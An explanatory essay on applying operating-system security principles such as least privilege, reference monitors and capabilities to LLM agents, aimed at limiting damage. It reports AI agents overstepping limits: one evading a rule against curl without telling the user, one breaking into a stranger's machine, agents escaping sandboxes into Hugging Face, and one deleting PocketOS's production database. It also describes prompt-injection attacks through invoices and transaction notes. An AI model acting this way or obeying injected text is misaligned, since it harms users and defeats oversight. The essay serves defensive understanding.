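# Operating-system security principles applied to AI models that make mistakes

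## What were operating-system protections built to do?

An operating system is the software that lets many programs, and often many people, share one computer. It allocates memory and processor time, keeps files on disk, and manages connections to screens, printers and networks. It also has to stop one program from reading or damaging what belongs to another. Engineers began building mechanisms for this in the 1960s, when several people first worked on one computer at once, and by the mid-1970s they had a vocabulary and a set of design principles that textbooks still teach.

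Those principles now have a second use. Companies build software that turns a language model's text output into actions such as sending mail, changing files and paying bills. The output can differ between runs, and it can be wrong because the model made a mistake or because someone misled it. Whether ideas from the shared computers of the 1970s can limit the resulting harm depends partly on what their inventors wanted them to do. The inventors had careless programs in mind as well as hostile ones.

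### How a computer keeps programs apart

A process is a running program together with the memory it uses. The kernel is the core of the operating system and the one program with full control of the hardware. Other programs, such as word processors and web servers, have less control, and the hardware enforces that limit.

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) describes the simplest version of this arrangement, which uses two pieces of hardware. The first is a register, a small store inside the processor, that holds two numbers. The base is the lowest memory address the current program may use, and the bound sets how far beyond the base it may go. The second is circuitry that checks every memory reference against these limits. With a base of 40,000 and a bound of 10,000, a program can reach only about 10,000 locations, starting at 40,000.

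The register protects nobody if the program can load new numbers into it. So the processor has an extra bit, the privileged state bit, and allows changes to the register only while that bit is on. The kernel (Saltzer and Schroeder call it the supervisor) runs with the bit on, and ordinary programs run with it off. An ordinary program can turn the bit on only with an instruction that also transfers control to the kernel, at an entry point the kernel's designers fixed in advance, so the program never chooses the next instruction while the bit is on.

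This planned entry into the kernel is the basis of the system call, which a process uses to request an operation it cannot perform itself, such as opening a file, sending data over a network, or starting another program. The process supplies the details, for example the name of a file and a request to write to it. The kernel identifies the calling process, checks whether it has permission, and either performs the operation or returns an error.

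The kernel can enforce these protections without analyzing the program. The limit at 40,000 holds whether the program is correct, buggy or malicious. In *Redundancy and Robustness in Memory Protection*, Lampson used "absolute" for protection that is claimed to hold no matter what program runs inside the barrier, but he was wary of such claims. The guarantee depends on the hardware and software around the program working correctly. It also depends on the barrier being defined correctly, because the machine will enforce a barrier even if someone made a mistake in setting it up.

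### Who may do what to what

In access control, a subject is whatever makes a request, either a user or a process acting for one. An object is what the request concerns, such as a file, a stretch of memory or a printer. *Operating System Structures to Support Security and Reliable Software* (1976), a National Bureau of Standards survey by Theodore Linden, explains that each type of object has its own modes of access. A file has "read" and "write", while a bank account record might have "debit account". A protection domain is the set of access rights a subject has at a given moment.

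Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, put all this into one table, the access matrix, with a row for each domain, a column for each object and the permitted operations in the cells. For a small accounts office it could look like this:

| | Mailbox | Supplier register | Company bank account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail program | read, write | | |
| Accounts program | | read, write | read balance, debit |
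| Backup program | read | read | |

An empty cell means no access. The system lets the accounts program debit the bank account because the cell for that program and account contains "debit", and it refuses the mail program because the corresponding cell is empty. Most cells in a real matrix are empty, so designers store the matrix in pieces. Either each object has a list of the subjects that may use it (an access control list), or each subject holds unforgeable tokens, called capabilities, for the objects it may use.

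The table is the policy, an explicit statement of which actions and information flows the system allows. The code that looks up the cell and refuses or proceeds is the mechanism. *Access Control Fundamentals*, a textbook chapter on operating-system security, also distinguishes a specification of access rights from the component that enforces it, and the designers of Hydra, an operating system from Carnegie-Mellon University, argued in 1975 for keeping policy and mechanism separate. With this separation, an office can take the debit right away from a program without changing the enforcing code, and experts can examine that code once and rely on it under many policies. However, a mechanism that works perfectly will still enforce a bad policy.

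### Malice or error

Lampson wrote in 1971 that the original purpose of protection was "to keep one user's malice or error from harming other users". He listed three kinds of harm: one user could destroy or alter another's data, read or copy it without permission, or degrade the other's service, in the extreme case by crashing the whole system. None of these requires intent. For example, a program with a misplaced instruction can overwrite another user's file as thoroughly as a saboteur can.

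He then observed that each of these reasons is just as strong if "user" is replaced with "program". If the system can guarantee that an error in one module won't affect the others, people can have more confidence in a large system, because the protection works as a set of fire walls. Protection had started as a way to keep strangers on a shared machine out of each other's files, but it also became a way for one author to keep the parts of his own program from damaging each other.

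Least privilege, the rule that each program should have only the permissions its job requires, comes from the same thinking. Saltzer and Schroeder put accidents first in their case for it: "Primarily, this principle limits the damage that can result from an accident or error." That reason applies to code that is faulty but not malicious. They add that when fewer programs hold a given privilege, fewer unintended or improper uses can occur, and an investigator who suspects misuse has fewer programs to audit.

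Others reached the idea through work on reliability. Peter Denning's "Fault-Tolerant Operating Systems" (1976) lists least privilege among four principles of fault tolerance, a system's ability to keep working after part of it fails. A system is unlikely to manage that unless it can confine an error to the part where it began. In a survey for the National Bureau of Standards the same year, Linden wrote that debugging and testing often accounted for half of a program's cost, and that both get easier when an error's effects stay inside the module where it occurs. He estimated that inadequate security cost perhaps several hundred million dollars a year, and thought this was a small fraction of the cost of faulty software. He thought many security controls might not be worth their cost if reliability did not require similar ones.

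A feature that prevents mistakes may do nothing to stop an adversary, though a barrier strong enough to stop an adversary will also contain mistakes. Saltzer and Schroeder left features that only prevent mistakes out of their definition of protection. Many widely sold systems of 1975 had such features and still could not stop a determined user from reading all the information on the machine. Lampson distinguished accidents from malice. Accidents are hardware failures, bugs and users' slips, and defending against them means limiting the damage and detecting it quickly. A malicious attacker acts on purpose and looks for the weak point, and the attacks people fear most are those hardest to detect afterwards, such as espionage and small unobtrusive changes.

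Even a strong barrier doesn't stop errors that a program makes within its user's authority. Lampson mentioned that many systems, including several he had helped design, could not prevent a program still full of bugs from deleting all of its user's files. The program ran with the user's authority, which included the right to delete those files, so the access matrix allowed it.

### Eight principles

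Saltzer and Schroeder thought no one knew how to build a large system without flaws. In penetration exercises on many general-purpose systems, ordinary users had always been able to write programs that obtained information they were not authorized to access. Lacking a method for preventing flaws, Saltzer and Schroeder collected eight principles from experience, which they expected to reduce the number and seriousness of flaws.

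- Economy of mechanism: keep the design of the protection small and simple enough for people to inspect it line by line.
- Fail-safe defaults: refuse access unless a rule explicitly grants it.
- Complete mediation: check every access to every object for authority.
- Open design: rely on the secrecy of keys and passwords, and never on attackers' ignorance of how the mechanism works.
- Separation of privilege: where feasible, require two keys in different hands before a protected action can go ahead.
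- Least privilege: give every program and every user the smallest set of permissions that will do the job.
- Least common mechanism: minimise the machinery that all users share and depend on, because each shared part is a possible path for leaks and faults.
- Psychological acceptability: make the protection easy enough that people apply it correctly as a matter of routine.

Several of these principles depend on which mistakes people notice. In normal use, hardly anyone tries to get access they shouldn't have, so a mistake that would allow it can go unnoticed for years. That is why the design should be one that people can read in full. The case for fail-safe defaults is similar. When a system grants access only by explicit permission, a design mistake will probably cause it to refuse someone, who complains, and an engineer fixes it. If the system instead lists what is prohibited, a mistake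 tends to let someone in, and nobody complains.

Separation of privilege, like least privilege, guards against both accidents and deliberate misuse. When two people or programs each hold one of two required keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise the information, according to the paper. The paper's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and the rule that two people must each give the correct command before a nuclear weapon fires.

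Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that their principles serve best as warnings. They thought a design that violates one deserves careful review, which may show that the violation does not matter. They also borrowed two ideas from locks and safes, work factor (how much effort an attacker needs to get through) and compromise recording (making sure that a break-in leaves a trace), but thought that both applied imperfectly to computers.

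### The component that does the checking

If every access needs a check, the quality of the whole system depends on the mechanism that performs the checks. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, gave this mechanism its lasting form, the reference monitor, which checks every access by a subject to an object against the policy. A reference monitor has to meet three requirements.

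1. The system must always invoke it. A check that a program can walk around controls only the programs that do not try.
2. It must be tamperproof. If a program under control can rewrite the checking code or the table behind it, the program sets its own limits.
3. It must be small enough to verify. Otherwise nobody can say whether it does what its designers intended, and the first two properties become a matter of hope.

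The base-and-bound machine meets these requirements on a small scale. Its comparison circuit checks every memory reference, the privileged bit keeps ordinary programs from changing the limits, and the circuit is simple enough to check by hand.

The circuit depends on the kernel to load the two numbers, and if the kernel loads the wrong ones, the circuit will enforce the wrong limits. The trusted computing base, or TCB, is all the parts that must work correctly for the policy to hold. In an ordinary system these include the processor, the kernel, the login program that establishes who a user is, and the tools administrators use to edit the policy. "Trusted" here means that everyone depends on the part, whether or not it deserves that trust. A word processor is normally outside the TCB, because a bug in it can damage the user's documents but cannot break the memory barrier. Moving a component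 out of the TCB, so that its mistakes can no longer break the policy, is usually better than trying to make it perfect.

A trust boundary is the line that data or requests cross when they pass between components the designers trust to different degrees. A system call crosses the trust boundary between an arbitrary program and the kernel. The receiving side has to know where a message came from, and Lampson showed a way to guarantee this. In his idealised message system, every process has a number as its name, and the system itself attaches the sender's name to each message. When process 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the receiver gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9. The sender cannot change the first number, whatever it puts in the body of the message.

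Under discretionary access control, the creator of an object may change who has access to it. This suits people who share documents, but a program normally runs with its user's authority, so it can change the permissions too, either deliberately or because of a bug. Lampson's access matrix includes a small defence against this, a flag on each right that determines whether its holder may copy the right to others. Without the flag, he wrote, nothing could keep an undebugged subordinate program "from wantonly giving away access to objects".

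Under mandatory access control (MAC), a central authority sets rules that the users and programs subject to them cannot change. In military classification, for example, an officer cleared to read a Top Secret paper has no authority to give a friend a copy, however good the reason seems. Computer systems that use MAC attach labels to data to record its secrecy or trustworthiness, and formal models define how these labels combine as information moves. MAC is attractive for fallible software because a confused program still cannot change the rules that constrain it.

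### A model in a loop

A language model by itself can do very little harm to a file or a bank account, because it only produces text. An agent is a model that a developer runs in a loop with tools, so that its outputs become actions. The loop goes like this:

1. An ordinary program, which engineers often call the harness, assembles the context: all the text that the model will read on this turn. It contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and a description of the tools on offer.
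2. The model processes the context and produces an output. The output may be an answer for the user, or it may contain a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with particular arguments.
3. The harness picks out the tool call and runs the function, which might read a file, search a database or send a payment.
4. The harness adds the result of the function to the context.
5. The model processes the longer context and produces its next output. The loop ends when an output contains no further tool call, or when the harness reaches a limit on time or cost.

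A tool call resembles a system call because one component makes a request and another carries it out, so the request can be checked in between. The two are less alike in how they return results. A kernel returns data to a process whose author wrote its instructions beforehand, whereas the harness puts data into the same context as the model's instructions, and the model's next output depends on everything in that context.

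That allows prompt injection, where text the model reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. An attacker only has to put the text somewhere the model will read it, such as an email, a web page or a shared document, and doesn't need an account on the machine or a flaw in the kernel.

An assistant that pays a company's bills might have three tools. One reads messages in the company mailbox, one looks up a supplier in the register and returns the bank account on file, and one sends a payment. A stationery supplier emails an invoice for 1,840 euros. The model outputs a call to read the message, and the harness puts the text into the context. The model then looks up the supplier and gets an account number. Its third call requests a payment of 1,840 euros to that account, with the invoice number as the reference. The payment tool runs and returns the word "paid" to the context.

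This can go wrong without an attacker. The model may drop a decimal point and pay 184,000 euros for an invoice of 1,840.00. It may treat a reminder as a new bill and pay twice, or pick the wrong one of two suppliers with similar names. An attacker can also cause a wrong payment by sending a message that looks like an invoice and says that the supplier has changed banks, that the register is out of date and that the assistant should pay the new account directly. If the model complies, its tool call has the same form as a legitimate one.

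Linden's survey for the National Bureau of Standards opens with 339 cases of computer-related crime in 1974, with an average loss of $544,000. The figures came from conversations with Robert Courtney, who could not publish the case details, but work based on public reports suggested a similar average. Most cases were simple fraud by employees. Linden's example of a typical oversight is a clerk who can enter data into an accounts payable system so that checks go to a dummy corporation without anyone noticing. None of the frauds broke the operating system's defences. Linden wanted to automate the remedies used in manual bookkeeping, where different people held different duties, checked each other's work independently and could account for what they had done.

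In the access matrix, the invoice assistant is one subject with rights to three objects, and its cell for the bank account contains "debit". Mail from strangers crosses one trust boundary when it enters the model's context, and the model's output crosses another when it reaches the payment function. The worst-case damage is the largest loss that the permitted actions can cause, whatever the model outputs. If the payment function can pay any amount from the current account to any recipient, the worst-case damage is everything in the account.

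## What changes when a component is wrong some of the time?

The risk that the invoice assistant empties the company's account depends on how often the model proposes a wrong payment and whether anybody is trying to cause one. Engineers can try to make wrong proposals rarer, and they can use different tools to limit how much a wrong proposal can cost.

### Error, manipulation and unintended goals

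A wrong payment can have three causes. The model may make an ordinary mistake, such as dropping a decimal point. Someone may have manipulated it, as with the email about a change of bank account. Or the model may act on a goal the user did not intend. An assistant told to clear the backlog of unpaid invoices by Friday might pay the disputed ones too, because paying them also shortens the list.

Developers already see unintended goals in practice. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past a web-fetching tool's limits. The company says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a test report published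 with the model in July 2026, details one such case. The model was instructed not to fetch web addresses with shell commands, but when the approved tool could not open a page, it downloaded the page with curl, a command-line program. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned the rule and then argued that the rule did not apply. It did not tell the user.

Even with full records, people can struggle to tell why a model acted harmfully. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* describes an incident from January 2026 with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a practice machine. It accidentally made its target unusable and tried eight times to abandon the task, but had no way to do so. It then found an internet connection that the testers had left open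 by mistake, and broke into a machine belonging to an uninvolved organisation. It considered that the machine might be a stranger's in only 1% of its reasoning blocks. When Anthropic questioned the model later, it always described the machine as part of the exercise. The break-in could reflect an honest mistake or a disregard for harm. Anthropic called the disregard concerning, but worried less about this case than about the three break-ins it had already disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

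A check on the action itself doesn't need to establish why the model proposed it. Suppose the policy allows payments only to accounts in the supplier register. The checking code looks up the account number from the tool call and refuses the payment if the number isn't in the register. It does this whether the model misread a digit, obeyed a fraudster's email or had some aim of its own. The cause matters afterwards, because a misread layout and a fraudulent email call for different repairs. Whatever the cause, the check will still let through a payment of a plausible amount to the wrong registered supplier.

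### The model as an untrusted component

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, the security firm Gray Swan AI and several universities, turns this into a general rule that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security in the system around it. "Untrusted" means that the security argument doesn't depend on any assumption about how the model behaves or how well it resists manipulation, not that the model is hostile. A well-behaved model leaves less for the other defences to stop, but security must not depend on it alone. The requirement covers all three causes, and an action that the system blocks before it runs does not count as a violation.

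The paper argues against letting the model authorise its own actions. Natural-language instructions depend on context, so the model's reading of them is an unreliable basis for permission, and its behaviour can vary between runs. Making the model deterministic would not solve the problem, since an attacker could still cause errors by changing the input.

The guarantee holds only if the policy is right, the trusted computing base works, and every relevant action goes through the check. The paper notes that enforcing a policy does not show that the policy captures what the user wanted, and it lists this as an open research problem. It also does not address how to stop models from making false statements, flattering users or deceiving them. An assistant that is allowed to message a customer can send a polite but false answer without breaking this kind of rule.

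A critic might object that a capable enough model will find a hole in whatever confines it. The paper tests this objection against the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026. OpenAI was running agents in sandboxes, restricted environments that limit what a program can reach, with some of the models' own safeguards switched off. The agents used a shared service for downloading software packages to communicate between sandboxes and reach the internet. With no outside attacker directing them, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The paper argues that the old principles would have flagged the gaps in this barrier, so the incident does not show that barriers fail in general. That seems right about this incident. But the paper also concedes that it is difficult to build a barrier without gaps and validate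 it, particularly around large general-purpose services, and each gap is more dangerous when a model is searching for it.

The paper's evidence is an analysis of eleven past attacks on agents, showing how the principles could have prevented them, which is easier to do in hindsight. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of Progent, a tool that checks each tool call against explicit privilege rules. Progent cut the average success rate of prompt injection from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed with Progent in mind did no better, at 2.6%. They describe this as one small data point, on a weak model and with a single hand-written attack template.

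### The arithmetic of rare errors

Suppose the assistant pays 1,000 invoices in a month and each payment has a 0.2% chance of being wrong. Each one is then right with probability 0.998. If the errors are independent of each other, the chance that all 1,000 are right is 0.998 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, about 0.135. So the chance of at least one wrong payment is about 86%. For n actions with an error chance of p each, the formula is

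1 − (1 − p)^n

and the expected number of errors is n times p, which here is two a month.

The 86% figure depends on errors being independent, but the expected two errors a month does not. Models can repeat an error. If one supplier prints the order number where others print the total, the model may misread every invoice from that supplier. If errors came in batches of twenty, about one month in ten would contain a bad batch and the rest would have no errors, which still averages two a month. The office could then go many months without an error and conclude that the assistant doesn't make mistakes.

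Now the company caps each payment at €2,000. A dropped decimal point can no longer cost €184,000, and two ordinary errors cost at most €4,000. But if all 1,000 of the month's payments were wrong, the company could still lose €2 million. It could lose even more if the assistant made extra payments, because the cap doesn't limit their number. So the company also needs a total budget. If its invoices normally come to about €600,000 a month, a monthly budget of €650,000 removes most of that potential loss.

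| 1,000 payments a month, €2,000 cap on each | Expected wrong payments | Chance of at least one | Worst-case damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate 0.2% | 2 | 86% | €2,000,000 |
| Error rate 0.02% | 0.2 | 18% | €2,000,000 |
| Error rate 0.2%, monthly budget of €650,000 | 2 | 86% | €650,000 |

The last column of the table stays the same even if the model is ten times better, and changing the budget does not affect the error rate, p. Better training, clearer instructions and guard models that screen for attacks all lower p. In one of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 in a web browser, added safeguards cut the success rate of attacks from 8.0% to 1.4%. Lowering p is worthwhile because it reduces what the company loses in an ordinary month, and nobody would keep an assistant that got one payment in ten wrong, however tight its budget. But a defence that is more likely to fail as attempts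 are repeated "reduces incidents; it does not bound them", as Narisetty and colleagues put it. According to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), Anthropic warns in its documentation for agents that a model's behaviour is not a security control.

Limits on damage are also easier to improve without side effects. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that narrowing the set of permitted actions keeps everything the old rules blocked blocked, provided the enforcement works. Retraining a model, by contrast, may improve it on one kind of input and make it worse on another.

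### When someone else chooses the input

The 0.2% error rate in the example is an average over the invoices that happen to arrive. An attacker sends the invoice he thinks most likely to fool the model, and if it fails he can send another. The error rate then depends on his skill and patience as well as on the model.

The best-known figures on repeated prompt injection attempts are for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, and are now out of date. Gray Swan built the benchmark from attacks that thousands of expert testers had refined in a contest, keeping those that worked against several models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Bathgate's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* gives higher rates for rival models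 at a hundred attempts, with 87.8% for GPT-5.1 and 92% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Narisetty and colleagues mistakenly present the Opus 4.5 series as results from coding environments. In the model's system card, Anthropic reports results at one, ten and a hundred attempts for Gray Swan's tool-use benchmark, with targets such as unauthorised financial transactions. In a separate coding test, an automated attacker called Shade had up to 200 attempts to refine its attack. When the model used extended thinking, a setting in which it reasons at length before acting, Shade succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200. Without extended thinking, the figures were 0.7% and 17.5%.

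If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the formula would predict the results for many attempts from the result for one, but its predictions are too high every time. The table also includes tests of two models from 2026.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Independence would give | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, tool use | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
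| Claude Opus 4.5, tool use | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding, extended thinking | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect prompt injection | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, indirect prompt injection | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding, extended thinking | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |

The most likely explanation for the gap is that some scenarios are harder to attack than others. Suppose each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the scenarios and no chance in the rest. Attacks would then succeed 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 34% with ten and 63% with a hundred, which is almost exactly what Gray Swan measured. Other mixtures would fit these three numbers as well, so they don't prove that the scenarios divide this neatly. But with any mixture of easy and hard scenarios, repeated attempts succeed less often than they would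 if every scenario had the same average chance of success per attempt, because extra attempts are wasted on the hard ones.

This is good news for a company whose set-up is among the hard ones, but a company can't tell from the average whether its set-up is one of them. In the imagined mixture, each attempt against a company in the soft group has a 7.5% chance of succeeding, rather than the published 4.7%, and a patient attacker gets through almost every time. The gap also gives no reason to expect that the curve has levelled off at a hundred attempts, or that an attacker who finds something that works will go back to trying at random.

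The setting matters at least as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, failed in a coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, with extended thinking and no added safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. No attacks had succeeded against its predecessor in Anthropic's computer-use test with extended thinking, and Anthropic then said it would develop stronger attacks. If the newer model faced those attacks, the predecessor's result was partly due to weaker attacks.

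Persistence within one conversation also changes the attack success rate, by an amount that varies between models. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives results for fifteen models that Cisco attacked both with single prompts and over several turns. Success against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% with single prompts to 24.7% over several turns, and against Opus 4.6 it rose from 3.6% to 16.2%. Against Amazon's Nova Micro, it fell from 64.9% to 30.9%.

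Recent models are much better at resisting indirect prompt injection, where the malicious text sits in material that the agent reads. On a newer benchmark, Anthropic's Opus 5 card reports an attacker's chance of success within fifteen attempts as 2.0%, down from 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for Opus 4.5, which was tested on a different benchmark.

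In the coding tests, Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. The share of attempts that succeeded fell from 7.03% against Opus 4.8 to 0.56% against Opus 5, but the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded fell only from 23 to 13. So the average success rate improved much more than the number of scenarios in which a persistent attacker eventually succeeds. Adding software that inspects tool results before the model acts on them reduced that number from 13 to 4.

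The test conditions could overstate or understate the risk from a real attacker. Anthropic notes that its attacker practised on the test scenarios and had many attempts, while a real one usually doesn't know the target and risks detection with each attempt. In the coding test, however, Shade had trained against earlier models, and an attacker who trained against Opus 5 itself might do better. In a browser test with Anthropic's strongest safeguards, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is still compatible with success in about 2% of similar scenarios.

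Two system cards from September 2026 report further improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model's results were similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test in the document, and Anthropic calls Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on the indirect injection benchmark. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matches the bigger models' resistance to injection in coding and computer-use tests, but is less resistant than Opus 5.5 on a separate Gray Swan benchmark. Most of its remaining weakness on that benchmark is in operating graphical interfaces.

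### What kernels never had to assume

An unreliable component is arguably nothing new in operating-system design. Kernels never relied on programs being predictable, and they are built to handle processes that go wrong more than 0.2% of the time. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the parts that check a model's actions must withstand whatever the model sends them, as a kernel must safely handle any system call from a hostile process.

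Unlike designers of traditional systems, agent developers often put an unpredictable component inside the trusted computing base. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) observe in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that the model has become a central part of that base in many agents, because security depends on the model refusing bad requests. They compare this to building on a no-execute bit (a hardware feature that stops a processor from running data as if it were instructions) that works only some of the time. If a monitor correctly denies access 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the 1% of cases where it fails. The researchers suspect that provable defences on such a base may be impossible. Their argument no longer applies when the model is outside the trusted computing base and ordinary code checks its actions.

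Even then, an agent's permissions are harder to set than a phone app's. The app's developer knows what it is for and can list its permissions in advance, and others can read the code to see whether it needs them. An agent gets its task in a sentence, such as "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done", an example from Christodorescu and colleagues (GitLab is a site where programmers track their work). For this task, the agent needs to open that one page and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs to read the page but no longer needs to write on it, so its earlier permissions are now too broad. There is also no fixed program that others can read to check which permissions the agent needs.

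Repair is also different. When an ordinary program pays the wrong supplier, an engineer can usually reproduce the fault, find the line responsible and correct it, so that the same input will not cause the fault again. A model has no such line to correct, but its developer can retrain it. Retraining may make the fault rarer, but the developer then has to measure the rest of the model's behavior again.

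The checking code also has less of the information it needs. A kernel can check whether an address is below a limit by comparing two numbers, but whether 1,840 euros is the right amount depends on what the company ordered and what arrived. Like Lampson's bug-ridden program that could delete its user's files, an agent can do harm without exceeding its permissions. This is normal for an agent, because it is useful only when it acts with somebody's authority. Removing an invoice assistant's right to debit the account would prevent wrong payments, but it would also prevent the assistant from paying invoices.

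## Does least privilege still limit the damage?

If the invoice assistant can pay only suppliers in the register, and only within a monthly budget, nothing the model outputs can send money to anyone else or exceed the budget. The company can work this out from the list of permitted actions alone.

Write A for the set of actions an agent may take, and L(s) for the loss that a sequence of actions s would cause. The worst-case damage is

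W(A) = the maximum of L(s) over all sequences s of actions in A

If a developer removes actions from A, fewer sequences remain, so W can fall or stay the same but cannot rise.

The calculation is only as accurate as the list of permissions it uses. A permission may allow more than its owner believes, an agent may gain new permissions while it works, and another program with stronger permissions may act on what the agent writes.

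### Ambient authority and capabilities

On most computers, a program runs with its user's full authority and opens files by name, without specifying which of its rights it is using or why. Security researchers call this ambient authority. The program can use any right it holds for any purpose, so a word processor that needs one letter can also open the user's tax returns.

In 1966, Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described an alternative in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*. In their design, the system keeps a list of capabilities for each process. A capability is an unforgeable token that names one object and the operations allowed on it. To read a file, the process points to an entry in its list, which both identifies the file and proves the right to read it. A process without an entry for the tax returns therefore cannot even request them.

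On such a system, a word processor can start with no access to the user's documents. The user picks a file in a window that the operating system controls, and the system gives the word processor a capability for that file. Choosing the file also grants permission, so the user doesn't have to grant it separately.

Coding agents often run with ambient authority. If a developer starts one under her own account without confining it, the agent can read every file she can, including files that contain passwords.

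### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) illustrates the danger of ambient authority with a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, had permission to write files in a system directory because it recorded usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

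The operating system had enforced its rules correctly, but the compiler acted for two parties and held rights from both. When it opened a file by name, it had no way to indicate whose rights it was using. With capabilities, the user would have had to supply one for the output file, and he had none for the billing file.

An agent with broad credentials is a deputy in the same position. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a simulated bank. A user asks for her total spending in March 2022, and the agent fetches her last 100 transactions. An attacker has attached a note to one of them, written as if it came from the user, asking the agent to send money to a certain account before doing anything else. The agent sends $50. The attacker could only attach a note to a transaction, but the agent had the right to debit the user's account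 and did so on his instructions.

Capabilities solve less of this problem for a model than they did for the compiler. The compiler's code could always use the user's capability for debugging output and its own for statistics, but a model has no fixed link between a capability and its purpose. Suppose the invoice assistant holds one capability to pay the printer and another to pay the landlord. A misleading message from the printer might make it pay the landlord twice. The assistant still cannot pay a fraudster's account, because it has no capability for that account. The company can also prevent the mix-up by starting a fresh run of the assistant for each invoice and giving it only the capability to pay that supplier.

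### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car-rental businesses. No attacker was involved. Most of the details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted the day after the deletion. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* dates the deletion to 24 April.

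According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It was running in Cursor, a code editor with AI features, on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. When it encountered a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. For that it needed an API token, a secret string that a program sends with its commands to prove it has permission. It found one in a file unrelated to the task.

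Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains. He writes that he did not know it could also delete volumes, and that Railway gave no warning when he created it. The agent sent a single deletion command with the token, and Railway's system deleted the production volume without asking for confirmation. The whole process took nine seconds and deleted both the live data and the backups, which were stored on the same volume.

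The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived at rental offices that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the offices rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

When he asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, but this one is consistent with an ordinary mistake. The agent's written instructions also prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

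Crane claimed that every Railway token is effectively "root", with unlimited rights. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers can choose a token for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and can limit a project token to one environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab admitted that Railway had not made the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

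This reply doesn't fully answer Crane's complaint. Abdelwahab describes the narrower tokens as limiting where the holder can act, and he mentions detailed permissions only for a separate scheme for outside apps. A token limited to the production environment might therefore still have allowed the deletion of the production volume. Crane needed a token that allowed only domain changes.

The two also disagree about the backups. Crane cited a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the customer had all its data back. Financial Express reported in *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* that Crane later confirmed the recovery, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted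 company's entire database gets their data* also describes the data as restored. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data, which matches Crane's first post and probably describes the situation before the recovery.

Older security principles cover each step:

| What happened | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The agent read a token in an unrelated file | Least privilege for files: the agent can open only what the staging task needs |
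| A token made for domains could delete volumes | Least privilege for tokens: the token covers domain settings alone |
| A staging task changed the production system | A trust boundary between environments: staging work has no credentials for production |
| One command was enough to delete the volume | Separation of privilege: a person has to approve the deletion separately |
| The backups disappeared with the volume | Separation of privilege: deleting backups takes a different right from deleting data |

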